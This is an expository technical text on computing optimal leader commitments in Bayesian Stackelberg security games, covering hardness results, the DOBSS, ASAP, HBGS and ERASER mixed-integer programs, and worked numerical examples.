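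In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009), Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala settled how good an approximation guarantee can be when the leader's payoffs are never negative. If there are τ follower types, the leader can find her best commitment against each type alone, test each of these τ commitments against the whole population and keep the best. This gives her at least 1/τ of the optimal payoff. Under the optimal commitment, at least one type contributes 1/τ or more of her payoff. The commitment made for that type earns at least as much from it, and the other types cannot reduce the total because her payoffs are never negative.

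With 50 types the guarantee is only 2% of the optimum, but essentially no better guarantee is possible unless P = NP. For any constant ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm that always came within a factor τ^(1−ε) of the optimum would imply P = NP, even for games with two follower actions. The proof again uses independent sets, but without the edge types that made Theorem 7's game easy to approximate. Each vertex type gets n from G if the leader plays his vertex and 0 otherwise. He gets 1 from B, plus another n² if she plays a neighbouring vertex. Even a small probability on a neighbour makes him choose B, so the types that play G always form an independent set. All types are equally likely, and the leader's best payoff is the size of the largest independent set divided by n, which is 2/3 on the path a–b–c. Independent set is known to be almost impossible to approximate, so the leader's best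 payoff is too.

The 1/τ guarantee is also weaker in security games than it seems, because a defender's payoffs are often losses and she must add a constant to make them non-negative. A fixed share of the shifted payoff may then be no better than what she would get by leaving the targets unguarded.

If the leader has no probabilities for the follower types and wants to maximise her payoff against the worst one, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP. Letchford and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which she can guarantee a payoff of 1 from games in which she can guarantee only 0, even when the follower has just four actions. Maximising her worst-case payoff is also NP-hard when she knows only a range for each of the follower's payoffs, and they left open how well it can be approximated. They concluded that these results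 give "some justification" for using exponential-time methods such as mixed-integer programming.

### What this means for games of practical size

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a solver may still finish a particular game with 20 rows and five types in a moment. The reductions also require both many rows and many types, and only games with many of both are intractable in general. If there are few types, the leader can solve one LP for every combination of their responses. Three types with ten actions each require 1,000 LPs, which is feasible, and the method takes polynomial time for any fixed number of types. If there are only two rows, a commitment is a single number p. As p goes from 0 to 1, a type with ten actions changes his response at most nine times, so 100 such types produce at most 900 switching points. Some optimal commitment is at one of these points or at p = 0 or p =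 1, so the leader can check these values instead of all 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of responses.

Such games do occur. In *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, Letchford (2013) judged that the mixed-integer program of Paruchuri and colleagues, though more compact than the separate LPs, still had serious scaling problems and was unusable in many settings. Neither these reductions nor random payoff tables, which Krever and colleagues found unrepresentative, are a good guide to when games become hard to solve.

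The difficulty comes from having to use one lottery against every type, but sometimes the leader can also send each type a separate signal about the action she has drawn, for example through announcements at different railway stations. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) studies this case. In its example, a firm assigns its research team to one of two products and wants to keep a start-up out of the market. With probability 0.55 the start-up would make product 1, and it stays out if the team works on product 1 with probability at least 2/3. Otherwise it would make product 2, and it stays out if the team works on product 2 with probability at least 1/2. No lottery can keep out both types, so the firm's best payoff without signals is 0.55.

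With signals, the firm can toss a fair coin to assign its team. It tells a product 2 start-up nothing, and that start-up stays out. It sends a product 1 start-up a warning whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when it is on product 2. After a warning the team is on product 1 with probability 2/3, so the start-up stays out, and warnings go out three quarters of the time. The firm's payoff rises to 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45 = 0.8625. (The paper gives 0.875, which weights the two types equally.)

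Solving a single LP of polynomial size gives the best combination of lottery and signals. This LP is essentially the merged LP from before, with one copy for each type and the same probabilities for the leader's rows in every copy. Its value is also an upper bound on what the leader can get without signals. For security games, however, Xu and colleagues found that the problem with signals is still NP-hard in general.

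### Security games with several attacker types

Theorem 7 doesn't establish whether solving security games is NP-hard, because they have a special structure. Guarding a target makes it less attractive to every type of attacker, whereas a row in Theorem 7's game can attract one type to G and push another towards B. Such structure sometimes makes a problem easy. In the simplest case, each guard covers one target and each attacker type hits one target. With a single type, the optimal commitment can then be computed in polynomial time.

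Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) proved in *Catcher-Evader Games* that the problem is NP-hard with several attacker types. They knew of no earlier proof, although the work at Los Angeles airport had used games of this kind from the start. Their reduction is from satisfiability, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that each of m clauses contains at least one true literal, where a literal is a variable or its negation.

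The game has a target for each of the 2n literals, a bonus target and a penalty target, and the defender has n guards. She gets 1 from an attack on the bonus target, a very large loss from an attack on the penalty target and 0 from an attack on a literal, whether or not a guard is there. There are 3n + m equally likely attacker types:

| Attacker types | Interested in | What they attack |
|---|---|---|
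| One for each literal | That literal and the bonus target | The bonus target if the literal is always guarded, otherwise the literal |
| One for each variable | The variable, its negation and the penalty target | The penalty target if both literals are ever guarded, otherwise an unguarded one |
| One for each clause | The literals in the clause and the penalty target | The penalty target if all of them are ever guarded, otherwise an unguarded one |

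For example, the clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" give six targets, two guards and eight types. Setting x to true and y to false satisfies both clauses, so the defender always guards the two false literals, "not x" and y. The types for these two literals attack the bonus target and nobody attacks the penalty target, so the defender gets 2/8.

In general, the defender can get n/(3n + m) exactly when the clauses are satisfiable. To earn that much, she needs n types to attack the bonus target. This requires guarding n literals all the time, which leaves no guards for the rest. The variable types prevent her from guarding both a variable and its negation. The clause types force her to leave a literal unguarded in each clause, so setting the unguarded literals to true satisfies the formula.

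The problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the payoffs are small whole numbers. Li and colleagues contrast this with a game in which a single attacker type hits several targets at once. The known proof for that game shows only weak NP-hardness, so an algorithm might still be fast when the input numbers are small. Letting one guard cover several targets also causes NP-hardness, and letting the players move more than once usually does too.

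### An open problem about Nash equilibrium

In a two-player normal-form game, an optimal commitment is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete to compute. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known polynomial-time algorithm in general. In security games with several attacker types, an optimal commitment seems to be harder to find than a Nash equilibrium.

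Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of these games can be found in polynomial time. In such an equilibrium, the defender's lottery is a best response to the attacks she expects on average over the attacker types, and each type's attack is a best response to her lottery. He prepared the question for a research programme in 2015 and posted it again in October 2026. No solution had appeared by early December.

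Li and colleagues give an algorithm that looks fast in experiments. It starts with no guards, so each attacker type attacks its favourite target. It then adds guarding probability a little at a time and shifts the attacks so that both sides are always playing best responses. Each step takes polynomial time, but the proven bound on the number of steps grows like 3 raised to the number of types times the number of targets. In the experiments, the number of steps grew only about linearly, but the games were random, with payoffs drawn uniformly from small ranges, so this is weak evidence about the worst case. A linear-time algorithm is unlikely, because finding these equilibria is at least as hard as finding minimum-cost fractional matchings, a standard network problem.

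It doesn't matter which equilibrium the defender computes if equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any of her equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategies of the attackers. This can fail in the games of Li and colleagues, although they stated that it always holds. For example, suppose one guard protects three targets against three equally likely attacker types. The defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target and nothing otherwise. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff for attacking an unguarded target, then a guarded one.

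| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, −1 |
| Type 2 | 3, 2 | 4, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Type 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 10, 9 |

In one equilibrium the guard always stands at C, and types 1, 2 and 3 attack A, B and C respectively. In another the guard is at A or B with probability 1/2 each. Type 1 then prefers B, where he gets 2.5 rather than 2, type 2 prefers A for the same reason, and type 3 still attacks C. In both equilibria each target is attacked with probability 1/3, so the defender is indifferent about where to put her guard. But the equilibria are not interchangeable, because if the defender plays her strategy from the first and the attacker plays his from the second, type 1 gets 3 from attacking B when he could have got 4 from A.

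The example relies on the attack probabilities balancing exactly, and a slight change to the type probabilities would break it. Conitzer claims only that interchangeability appears to hold in generic games, citing a 2026 manuscript credited to OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra.

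## The DOBSS program for several possible attackers

When there are many attacker types, most combinations of their responses are often impossible or clearly bad for the defender. DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), a mixed-integer program that Paruchuri and colleagues published in 2008, can discard these combinations in large groups instead of solving an LP for each. It has a 0/1 variable for every action of every attacker type, and branch and bound searches over these variables.

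DOBSS applies to any Bayesian Stackelberg game with one leader type. The leader knows the possible follower types, their payoffs and their probabilities, but not which type she is facing, and she commits to one mixed strategy against all of them. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) studies a leader who lacks this knowledge of the types.

### Turning the follower's choice into constraints

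In the simplest case, with one follower, the leader's problem contains a second optimisation problem, because the follower picks his best column after learning x. A MILP solver accepts only linear equations and inequalities as constraints, so the follower's problem has to be rewritten as linear constraints that hold exactly when he plays a best response.

Once the leader has fixed x, the follower's expected payoffs C(x, j) are just numbers. If q(j) is the probability that he plays column j, he solves this LP:

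> maximise Σ C(x, j) q(j)
>
> subject to Σ q(j) = 1 and q(j) ≥ 0 for every column j

Every LP has a companion problem, its dual, with the same optimal value whenever an optimum exists. The dual of the follower's LP has one variable, a:

> minimise a
>
> subject to a ≥ C(x, j) for every column j

Because a is the smallest number that is at least as large as every column's payoff, it equals the highest of those payoffs, which is what the follower gets from a best response.

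If q and a satisfy the constraints of their own LPs, then by a standard theorem they are both optimal exactly when q(j) × (a − C(x, j)) = 0 for every column j. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that the follower puts probability only on columns that give him a payoff of a. For example, if the leader in the 2x2 game plays D with probability 0.4, the follower gets 0.6 from L and 0.4 from R. Then a = 0.6, and q(R) must be 0 because R gives him 0.2 less than a.

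Complementary slackness involves no maximisation, but it multiplies variables together, which a linear program doesn't allow. Paruchuri and colleagues get around this by requiring each q(j) to be 0 or 1. The leader loses nothing, because the follower does not need to randomise. The condition then becomes

> 0 ≤ a − C(x, j) ≤ (1 − q(j)) M for every column j

where M is a large constant. If q(j) = 1, the right-hand side is zero and a must equal C(x, j). If q(j) = 0, the right-hand side is M, which is large enough to have no effect. The 0/1 variable thus switches the upper limit on or off, and optimisers call this a big-M constraint. The lower limit always applies, so no column can pay the follower more than a, and the column he selects pays him exactly a.

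The leader now maximises Σ R(i, j) x(i) q(j) over x, q and a together. If several columns tie for the follower, the solver selects the one that is best for the leader, as the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

The introductory example in the original paper is a variant of the 2x2 game in which the follower gets 2 rather than 1 at (D, R), which matters when testing code against the paper. The paper correctly gives the leader's payoff from an even mix as 3.5, but this is not optimal. The follower already switches to R when the leader plays D with probability 1/3, which gives the leader her best payoff of 11/3, or about 3.67.

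### Adding types

Suppose the follower in the 2x2 game is type 1 with probability 0.7 and type 2 with probability 0.3. Type 1 has the follower payoffs used so far. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then type 1's, then type 2's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 1 |
| D | 1, 0, 3 | 3, 1, 0 |

From here on, p is the probability that the leader plays D. As before, type 1 is willing to play R when p is at least 1/2. Type 2 gets 3p from L and 1 − p from R, so he is willing to play R when p is at most 1/4. The leader gets 2 − p from a follower who plays L and 4 − p from one who plays R. She would like both types to play R, but no value of p makes both willing to.

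The older way to handle such a game is the Harsanyi transformation, which treats the types as a single follower who chooses an action for each type before the type is drawn at random. Each column of the transformed game is one combination of the types' actions, and each payoff is an average weighted by the type probabilities. In the transformed game below, the column LR means that type 1 plays L and type 2 plays R.

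| | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 0.7 | 2.6, 1 | 3.4, 0 | 4, 0.3 |
| D | 1, 0.9 | 1.6, 0 | 2.4, 1.6 | 3, 0.7 |

This is an ordinary two-player table, so the method of one LP per column solves it. But each new type multiplies the number of columns by the number of actions that type has. Fourteen types with two actions each produce 16,384 columns.

DOBSS avoids building this table by giving each type θ its own variables q(θ, j) and a(θ) and its own big-M constraints, while all types share the same x. The leader's objective becomes Σ π(θ) R(θ, i, j) x(i) q(θ, j), where π(θ) is the probability of type θ and the sum runs over types, rows and columns.

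Paruchuri and colleagues prove that this decomposition gives the same optimum as the Harsanyi table, because a type's payoff depends on the leader's strategy and his own action, but not on what another type would have done. If every type plays a best response, no other combination of actions can raise the weighted sum of their payoffs, so their joint column is a best response in the Harsanyi table. Conversely, if some type θ could gain g by switching his action, the column that changes only that action would pay the combined follower π(θ)g more, so the original column would not be a best response. The leader's payoffs also agree, since each of her entries in the Harsanyi table is defined as the average of her payoffs against the separate types.

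Only the followers' problem can be split this way. The leader must still choose a single strategy x against the whole population of followers, so DOBSS can't split her problem into separate small games. Conitzer and Sandholm's NP-hardness result makes it unlikely that any method could.

### Removing the products

The objective still multiplies x(i) by q(θ, j). A quadratic objective of this kind is non-convex, which means that a point can be better than all its neighbours without being the best overall. Because q(θ, j) is 0 or 1, DOBSS can remove the products without any loss of accuracy. It introduces a new variable z(θ, i, j) to stand for x(i) q(θ, j), the joint probability of row i and column j when the follower is of type θ. The program becomes:

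> maximise Σ π(θ) R(θ, i, j) z(θ, i, j) over all types, rows and columns

subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Holds for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Σ z(θ, i, j) = 1, summing over i and j | every type | Each type's cells form a probability distribution |
| Σ q(θ, j) = 1, summing over j | every type | Each type selects exactly one column |
| q(θ, j) ≤ Σ z(θ, i, j), summing over i | every type and column | All of a type's probability lies in the column he selects |
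| Σ z(θ, i, j) = x(i), summing over j | every type and row | Every type faces the same mixed strategy |
| 0 ≤ a(θ) − Σ x(i) C(θ, i, j) ≤ (1 − q(θ, j)) M, summing over i | every type and column | The selected column is a best response |

Each z lies between 0 and 1, each q is 0 or 1, and a(θ) can be any number, since a follower's best payoff may be negative. The original program uses type 1's row sums in place of a separate variable x(i). It also includes the constraints that no row sum or column sum exceeds 1, which already follow from the first constraint.

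To see that z equals the product, suppose type θ selects column h. The third constraint then requires the cells of column h to sum to at least 1. All of the type's cells together sum to exactly 1, so every cell outside column h is zero. In each row i, this leaves only the cell in column h, which the fourth constraint sets to x(i). Every cell therefore equals x(i) q(θ, j).

The argument fails if q is fractional. A type's probability can then be spread over several columns, and the LP relaxation may have a value that no actual commitment can achieve.

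The variables z resemble those of the merged LP. That LP needs no integer variables because the leader can take any column with positive probability in its solution and rescale it into a mixed strategy. With several types, rescaling would generally give a different mixed strategy for each type, but the leader can commit to only one. The 0/1 variables avoid the need to rescale by putting each type's probability in a single column.

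### Solving the two-type game

Two types with two actions each have four possible pairs of responses, few enough to check by hand.

| Type 1 | Type 2 | Values of p that allow it | Leader's payoff | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | none | – | – |
| R | L | 1/2 to 1 | 3.4 − p | 2.9 at p = 1/2 |
| L | R | 0 to 1/4 | 2.6 − p | 2.6 at p = 0 |
| L | L | 1/4 to 1/2 | 2 − p | 1.75 at p = 1/4 |

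The leader should play U and D with equal probability, which gives her 2.9. In the DOBSS solution, q(1, R) and q(2, L) are 1 and the other two q variables are 0. The z variables are 1/2 in both cells of column R for type 1 and both cells of column L for type 2, and the other four are 0. The best-response payoffs are a(1) = 1/2 and a(2) = 3/2. The objective is 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 2.9, as in the table.

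The leader accepts a worse response from type 2 here because type 2 is less likely to appear. If type 1 has probability w instead of 0.7, the pair (R, L) is worth 1.5 + 2w at p = 1/2 and the pair (L, R) is worth 4 − 2w at p = 0. Both are worth 2.75 at w = 5/8. When w falls below 5/8, the optimal strategy jumps from an even mix to always playing U.

The defender's strategy changes abruptly at this point, but her best payoff does not, so she loses little if she misjudges w slightly. For example, if she believes that w is above 5/8 and plays the even mix when the true value is 0.6, she gets 2.7 instead of 2.8.

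### How large M must be

Paruchuri and colleagues say only that M is a large constant, but the payoffs determine how large it needs to be. When an attacker of type θ does not select column j, M must be at least the difference between his best-response payoff and C(θ, x, j). If his best response is column h, that difference is Σ x(i) [C(θ, i, h) − C(θ, i, j)], a weighted average of differences within single rows. It can't exceed the largest difference between two of his payoffs in the same row, so an M of that size is enough for his type.

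In the two-type game, type 1's payoffs differ by 1 in both rows, while type 2's differ by 1 in row U and by 3 in row D. M = 3 is therefore enough for both types, and M = 1 would be enough for type 1's constraints.

If M is too small, the solver can return a wrong answer without warning. With M = 0.5, type 2 can select L only if 3p − (1 − p) ≤ 0.5, so p can be at most 3/8. But type 1 selects R only if p is at least 1/2, so the program excludes the pair (R, L). The solver would report an optimum of 2.35 at p = 1/4, where type 1 plays L and type 2 plays R. That commitment is valid and its payoff is correct, so the output gives no indication that a better one exists. An unnecessarily large M can also loosen the bounds and cause numerical errors.

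### Variables and search nodes

With m rows, n columns and τ types, DOBSS has mnτ variables z, nτ binary variables and τ variables a. Paruchuri and colleagues count 4nτ + 2mτ + 2τ constraints. The two-type game therefore has eight z variables, four binary variables and 28 constraints. The program grows in proportion to the number of types, whereas the Harsanyi table has n^τ columns and so grows exponentially.

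*Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security* (Jain, Pita and colleagues, 2008) reports that the defender in the Los Angeles airport game had 784 actions and faced up to four attacker types with eight actions each. Four types have 4,096 possible combinations of responses, but DOBSS needs only 32 binary variables, along with 25,088 z variables, and it took about 80 seconds.

The DOBSS program is small but can still take a long time to solve. Each of the τ types selects one of n columns, so there are n^τ ways to set the binary variables. In the worst case, the branch-and-bound tree has on the order of n^τ nodes, each with an LP to solve. The multiple-LP method always solves n^τ LPs, and each one, built from the Harsanyi table, has m variables and about n^τ constraints. Paruchuri and colleagues prove an exponential advantage for DOBSS because the LPs at its nodes only have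 a size of order mnτ.

This comparison is unfair because the older method doesn't need so many constraints. The decomposition argument applies to it as well, so each LP can require each type's action to be a best response for that type. Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe write the LPs this way in *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2011). With 14 types and two actions, each LP then has 14 best-response constraints instead of 16,383. In this form, the multiple-LP method has a better worst-case bound than DOBSS, since it solves as many LPs as DOBSS does in the worst case and each one is smaller.

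DOBSS has an advantage only when branch and bound discards combinations before reaching them. For example, if the solver has found a commitment worth 2.9, and no commitment on the branch where type 1 plays L can be worth more than 2.6, it can discard all the combinations on that branch at once. How often this happens depends on the game and on how tight the bounds are.

Repeated play leads to much larger programs of the same kind. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) considers a leader who plays T rounds against a follower and can adapt to the follower's actions. Its MILP has nTτ binary variables, one for each action, type and round, but the number of continuous variables grows like n^T. For a fixed number of types and rounds, the problem can still be solved in time polynomial in the numbers of actions.

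### Two earlier programs

DOBSS grew out of a heuristic called ASAP (Agent Security via Approximate Policies), which Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2007) introduced in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*. ASAP considers only mixed strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k for a chosen whole number k. Such strategies are easy to explain and carry out. With k = 10, for instance, a guard commander could write a route on each of ten cards, repeating the more likely routes, and draw one card each morning.

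In the two-type game, ASAP finds the optimum if k is even, because the leader can then play D with probability 1/2. With k = 3, she can play D only with probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Her best choice is 2/3, which gives her about 2.73, or 0.17 less than the optimum. But type 1 now strictly prefers R, so she no longer depends on his breaking a tie in her favour. Paruchuri and colleagues noted in 2007 that ties are unlikely under ASAP if the payoffs are random, since the leader has only finitely many strategies.

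The ASAP program is almost identical to DOBSS, except that the z variables must be whole numbers from 0 to k, which makes it harder to solve. With seven houses and eight types in the patrol game described below, ASAP has 2,352 integer variables in addition to the 56 binary ones. DOBSS drops the restriction to multiples of 1/k, which makes the method exact and removes most of the integer variables.

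The other earlier program, MIP-Nash, which Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Conitzer published in 2005, finds the Nash equilibrium that is best for a chosen player. It has a 0/1 variable for each pure strategy of both players, which forces either the strategy's probability or the player's regret from using it to be zero. For a game with types, it needs the Harsanyi table as input and returns the leader's best Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Since that equilibrium assumes simultaneous moves, the leader's strategy must also be a best response to the followers, a condition that DOBSS does not impose. In the two-type game, U still strictly dominates D, so the leader plays U in every equilibrium. Type 1 then plays L, type 2 plays R, and MIP-Nash returns 2.6, while DOBSS returns 2.9. If type 1's probability is below 5/8, both programs return U, and the leader gains nothing from being able to commit.

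### The experiments of 2008

Paruchuri and colleagues compared the four methods on a patrol game taken from the ASAP paper. A security robot visits two of m houses in some order, and a robber who knows the probability of each route chooses one house to rob. If the robot doesn't visit that house, he gets the value of the goods and the defender loses what they are worth to her. If it does, it may catch him, and it is more likely to do so the earlier it arrives. Suppose the goods are worth 3/4 to both sides, a capture is worth 1/2 to the defender and costs the robber 1, and the robot catches him half the time at the second house on its route. If he robs that house, both sides expect −1/8. (The payoff table in the 2007 paper swaps this entry with the matching one for the other house.)

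The researchers created different types of robber by adding random amounts to a base set of payoffs. They then rescaled each type's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so M = 1 would have been enough. They tested two to seven houses and one to fourteen types, with 20 random games for each setting. They ran CPLEX 8.1 on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes.

| Houses | Multiple LPs and MIP-Nash | DOBSS |
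|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 seconds with 14 types | under 0.1 seconds with 14 types |
| 3 | at most 7 types within the time limit | 14 types in under 10 seconds |
| 4 | at most 5 types within the time limit | 14 types within 400 seconds |
| 5, 6 and 7 | too slow to include | up to 12, 9 and 8 types respectively |

Beyond the limits in the last row, almost no game was solved within the time allowed. DOBSS's running times rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they also grew exponentially with the number of types, but much more slowly than those of the older exact methods.

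The result for two houses is the most dramatic but the least informative. The robot has only two routes, so the game has two rows and each of the 14 types has at most one switching point. Unless some of these points coincide, at most 15 of the 16,384 combinations are feasible, and the multiple-LP method spent nearly all of its 1,000 seconds on LPs without a solution. Checking the switching points directly would have taken almost no time. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* extends this idea to any fixed number of rows. It proves that the number of feasible combinations grows only polynomially with the number of types, and it lists them by moving between neighbouring regions of the leader's strategies, changing one response at a time. But the exponent grows with the number of rows, so the guarantee is of little use for the seven-house game, which has 42 routes.

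The tests with more houses are more informative about DOBSS, though the older exact methods also had to use the Harsanyi table. The multiple-LP runs included all of that table's constraints, so the measured speed-up combines the benefits of branch and bound and a more compact description. The measured times exclude building the table, which helped the older methods a little.

ASAP was nearly as fast as DOBSS, taking 162 seconds on average for every 100 that DOBSS needed across the games with five to seven houses. Its main fault was that it often reported that a game had no solution. This happened in more than 12.5% of games with five houses, about 18% with six, and about 20% with seven. Some of these percentages are upper bounds, because a few runs reached the time limit before ASAP had found any solution. The problem generally became more common with more houses and types, and a user could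 not predict which games it would affect.

These reports must have been wrong. Whatever lottery the leader chooses, each type has a best response to it, so ASAP's program always has a solution if M is large enough. Paruchuri and colleagues recognised the errors and attributed them to the restriction on the probabilities. That restriction alone can't make the program infeasible, so a numerical failure in the solver or a poor choice of M seems a more likely cause.

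ASAP's failures also affected the comparison of solution quality, because the researchers counted a report of infeasibility as a payoff of zero. On average, ASAP fell short of the optimum by 0.5% with two houses, 9.1% with three and 13.3% with four. On the games it could finish, MIP-Nash reached the optimum with two and three houses and fell almost 8% short with four. These results seem to conflict with the 2007 experiments, in which Paruchuri and colleagues found that ASAP stayed close to the optimum and beat MIP-Nash with both three and four houses. Those experiments covered only three random scenarios for each number of houses, so they are weaker evidence about typical games. They do suggest that ASAP's restriction reduces the payoff only slightly when the solver works properly. With three houses, k = 10 always gave at least 96% of the payoff from k = 80.

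### Pruning combinations before solving them

DOBSS remained the fastest general method for only a few years. In 2011, Jain and colleagues went back to solving one LP per combination of responses, but used the solutions of smaller games to skip some of the LPs. Their algorithm, HBGS, first solves the game against each type alone. If a type would never choose some action when he is the only follower, no combination in which he chooses it is feasible. For each remaining action, the leader's best payoff against that type alone is an upper bound on what she can get from him in the full game when he chooses that action.

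In the two-type game, the leader can get at most 2 from type 1 if he plays L and 3.5 if he plays R. From type 2 she can get at most 1.75 if he plays L and 4 if he plays R. Weighting these by the type probabilities gives a bound for every pair:

| Type 1, type 2 | Upper bound | What HBGS does |
|---|---|---|
| R, R | 3.65 | Solves the LP and finds it infeasible |
| R, L | 2.975 | Solves the LP and gets 2.9 |
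| L, R | 2.6 | Skips it, because 2.6 is below 2.9 |
| L, L | 1.925 | Skips it, because 1.925 is below 2.9 |

This avoids two of the four LPs, but that isn't worth the work of solving four small LPs to get the bounds. With many types, the reduction in work can be enormous. The best version of HBGS uses a hierarchy: it solves games with single types, then merges them into larger and larger groups. If a combination of responses is ruled out for a pair of types, as (R, R) is here, the solver can skip it in every larger game that includes that pair.

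On random games with six types and 30 actions for each player, this version took 231 seconds on average, compared with 12,594 for DOBSS. The multiple-LP method didn't finish within 24 hours, even though Jain and colleagues describe it with the compact constraints. This supports the view that pruning matters more than the size of each LP. With five actions per player, HBGS solved games with 50 types in just under an hour, while the other methods could not solve any game with more than 20 types within 24 hours.

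The bounds also let a user stop early and know how far the solution could be from the optimum. In games with six types, 50 actions and payoffs of up to 100, the exact method took about 12 hours. Accepting a solution within 1 unit of the optimum reduced this to about three hours, and accepting one within 10 units reduced it to 40 minutes. All these games had random payoffs, so the times may be different for security games. Regardless of the number of types, HBGS and DOBSS both need a variable for every row of the table, so neither can handle a defender with too many guard assignments to list.

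## Programs over coverage probabilities for many guards and targets

Ten guards can be assigned to a hundred targets in roughly 1.7 × 10¹³ ways. A payoff table with a row for each assignment and a column for each target would have 1.7 × 10¹⁵ cells and, with two eight-byte payoffs per cell, would fill about 28 petabytes. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) avoids listing the assignments. It describes the same game with 400 payoffs, four per target, and the defender's strategy with 100 coverage probabilities.

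### Four payoffs per target

The saving depends on an assumption about the payoffs. What each player gets depends only on which target the attacker hits and whether a guard is there. It makes no difference which guard it is, whether a second guard stands beside the first, or where the others are. Each target j then needs only four numbers:

| | Target j covered | Target j uncovered |
|---|---|---|
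| Defender | Dc(j) | Du(j) |
| Attacker | Ac(j) | Au(j) |

The defender's lottery affects these payoffs only through the coverage probability c(j), which is the total probability of all the guard assignments that include target j. If the attacker hits target j, the expected payoffs are:

> D(c, j) = c(j) Dc(j) + (1 − c(j)) Du(j) for the defender
>
> A(c, j) = c(j) Ac(j) + (1 − c(j)) Au(j) for the attacker

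Different lotteries can have the same coverage. With two guards and four targets, the defender can toss a coin to decide between covering targets 1 and 2 and covering targets 3 and 4, or pick one of the six pairs uniformly at random. Both lotteries cover each target with probability 1/2, so each player's expected payoff from an attack on a given target is the same under either one. The defender can therefore choose the coverage first and then look for a lottery that produces it.

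Suppose the defender has m guards, each of whom can cover any one target. Each c(j) must then lie between 0 and 1, and their sum can be at most m. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that if the sum is exactly m, some lottery over guard assignments produces these coverage probabilities. At any corner of the allowed region, all the values except possibly one are 0 or 1. Since m is a whole number, the last value must be 0 or 1 too, so each corner is a single guard assignment. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, and the weights are the lottery's probabilities. Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games* that the result still holds if some guards may stay idle.

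### The ERASER program

ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources) is a mixed-integer program that finds the best coverage. Besides the coverage probabilities, it has a 0/1 variable q(j) for each target, which is 1 if the attacker hits it, and two ordinary variables. The variable a is the attacker's best payoff and d is the defender's payoff. The program maximises d subject to these constraints:

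| Constraint | Holds for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ c(j) ≤ 1 | every target | Each coverage is a probability |
| Σ c(j) ≤ m | all targets together | The plan uses no more than m guards |
| Σ q(j) = 1, with each q(j) 0 or 1 | all targets together | The attacker hits exactly one target |
| 0 ≤ a − A(c, j) ≤ (1 − q(j)) M | every target | The target he hits is a best response |
| d ≤ D(c, j) + (1 − q(j)) M | every target | The defender gets her payoff from that target |

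The best-response constraint works as it does in DOBSS. The last constraint replaces the z variables in DOBSS, which remove the products of x and q from the objective. Here the objective is the single variable d. At the attacked target, q(j) is 1, so d can't exceed D(c, j), the defender's payoff there. At every other target, the constant M is large enough that the constraint doesn't restrict d. Maximising d therefore makes it equal to the defender's payoff at the attacked target. As in DOBSS, the solver breaks ties in the defender's favour, so the solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

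Casorrán and colleagues formulate ERASER for several attacker types. Each type has its own q, a and d, all types face the same coverage, and the objective is the average of the d values weighted by the type probabilities. With n targets and τ types, there are n + nτ + 2τ variables, regardless of the number of guards. The Los Angeles airport game, with eight targets and four types, would need 48 variables, whereas DOBSS used more than 25,000. Security games with several attacker types are still NP-hard, even in this simplest setting.

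### One small linear program per target

With one attacker type, the 0/1 variables are unnecessary. The defender can fix the target t that she wants him to attack and solve an ordinary linear program:

> maximise D(c, t)
>
> subject to A(c, t) ≥ A(c, j) for every other target j,
>
> Σ c(j) ≤ m, and 0 ≤ c(j) ≤ 1 for every target j

This method still solves one LP per follower action, but with coverage probabilities in place of the lottery over rows. A hundred targets require a hundred LPs with a hundred variables each. Kiekintveld and colleagues had left open how hard these games were. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) settled the question in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, using LPs of this kind to prove that the single-type problem can be solved in polynomial time.

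A game with one guard and three targets shows how the method works. Covered targets give both players 0, and uncovered ones give these payoffs:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Defender | −4 | −8 | −1 |

In the LP for target 1, the defender wants c(1) as high as possible, but the attacker must do at least as well attacking target 1 as target 2, so 10(1 − c(1)) ≥ 6(1 − c(2)). If the defender splits the whole guard between these two targets, c(2) is 1 − c(1) and the condition becomes 10 ≥ 16c(1). The best coverage is therefore (0.625, 0.375, 0). The attacker expects 3.75 from either of the first two targets and 2 from the third. He attacks target 1, and the defender gets −4 × 0.375 = −1.5.

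The solution to the LP for target 2 has the same coverage, but the attacker hits target 2 and the defender gets −8 × 0.625 = −5. The LP for target 3 is infeasible. Target 3 is worth at most 2 to the attacker, so to make him choose it, the defender would need coverage of at least 0.8 on target 1 and 2/3 on target 2, which is more than one guard can provide. The optimal plan is therefore the solution for target 1, although it relies on the attacker breaking a tie in the defender's favour.

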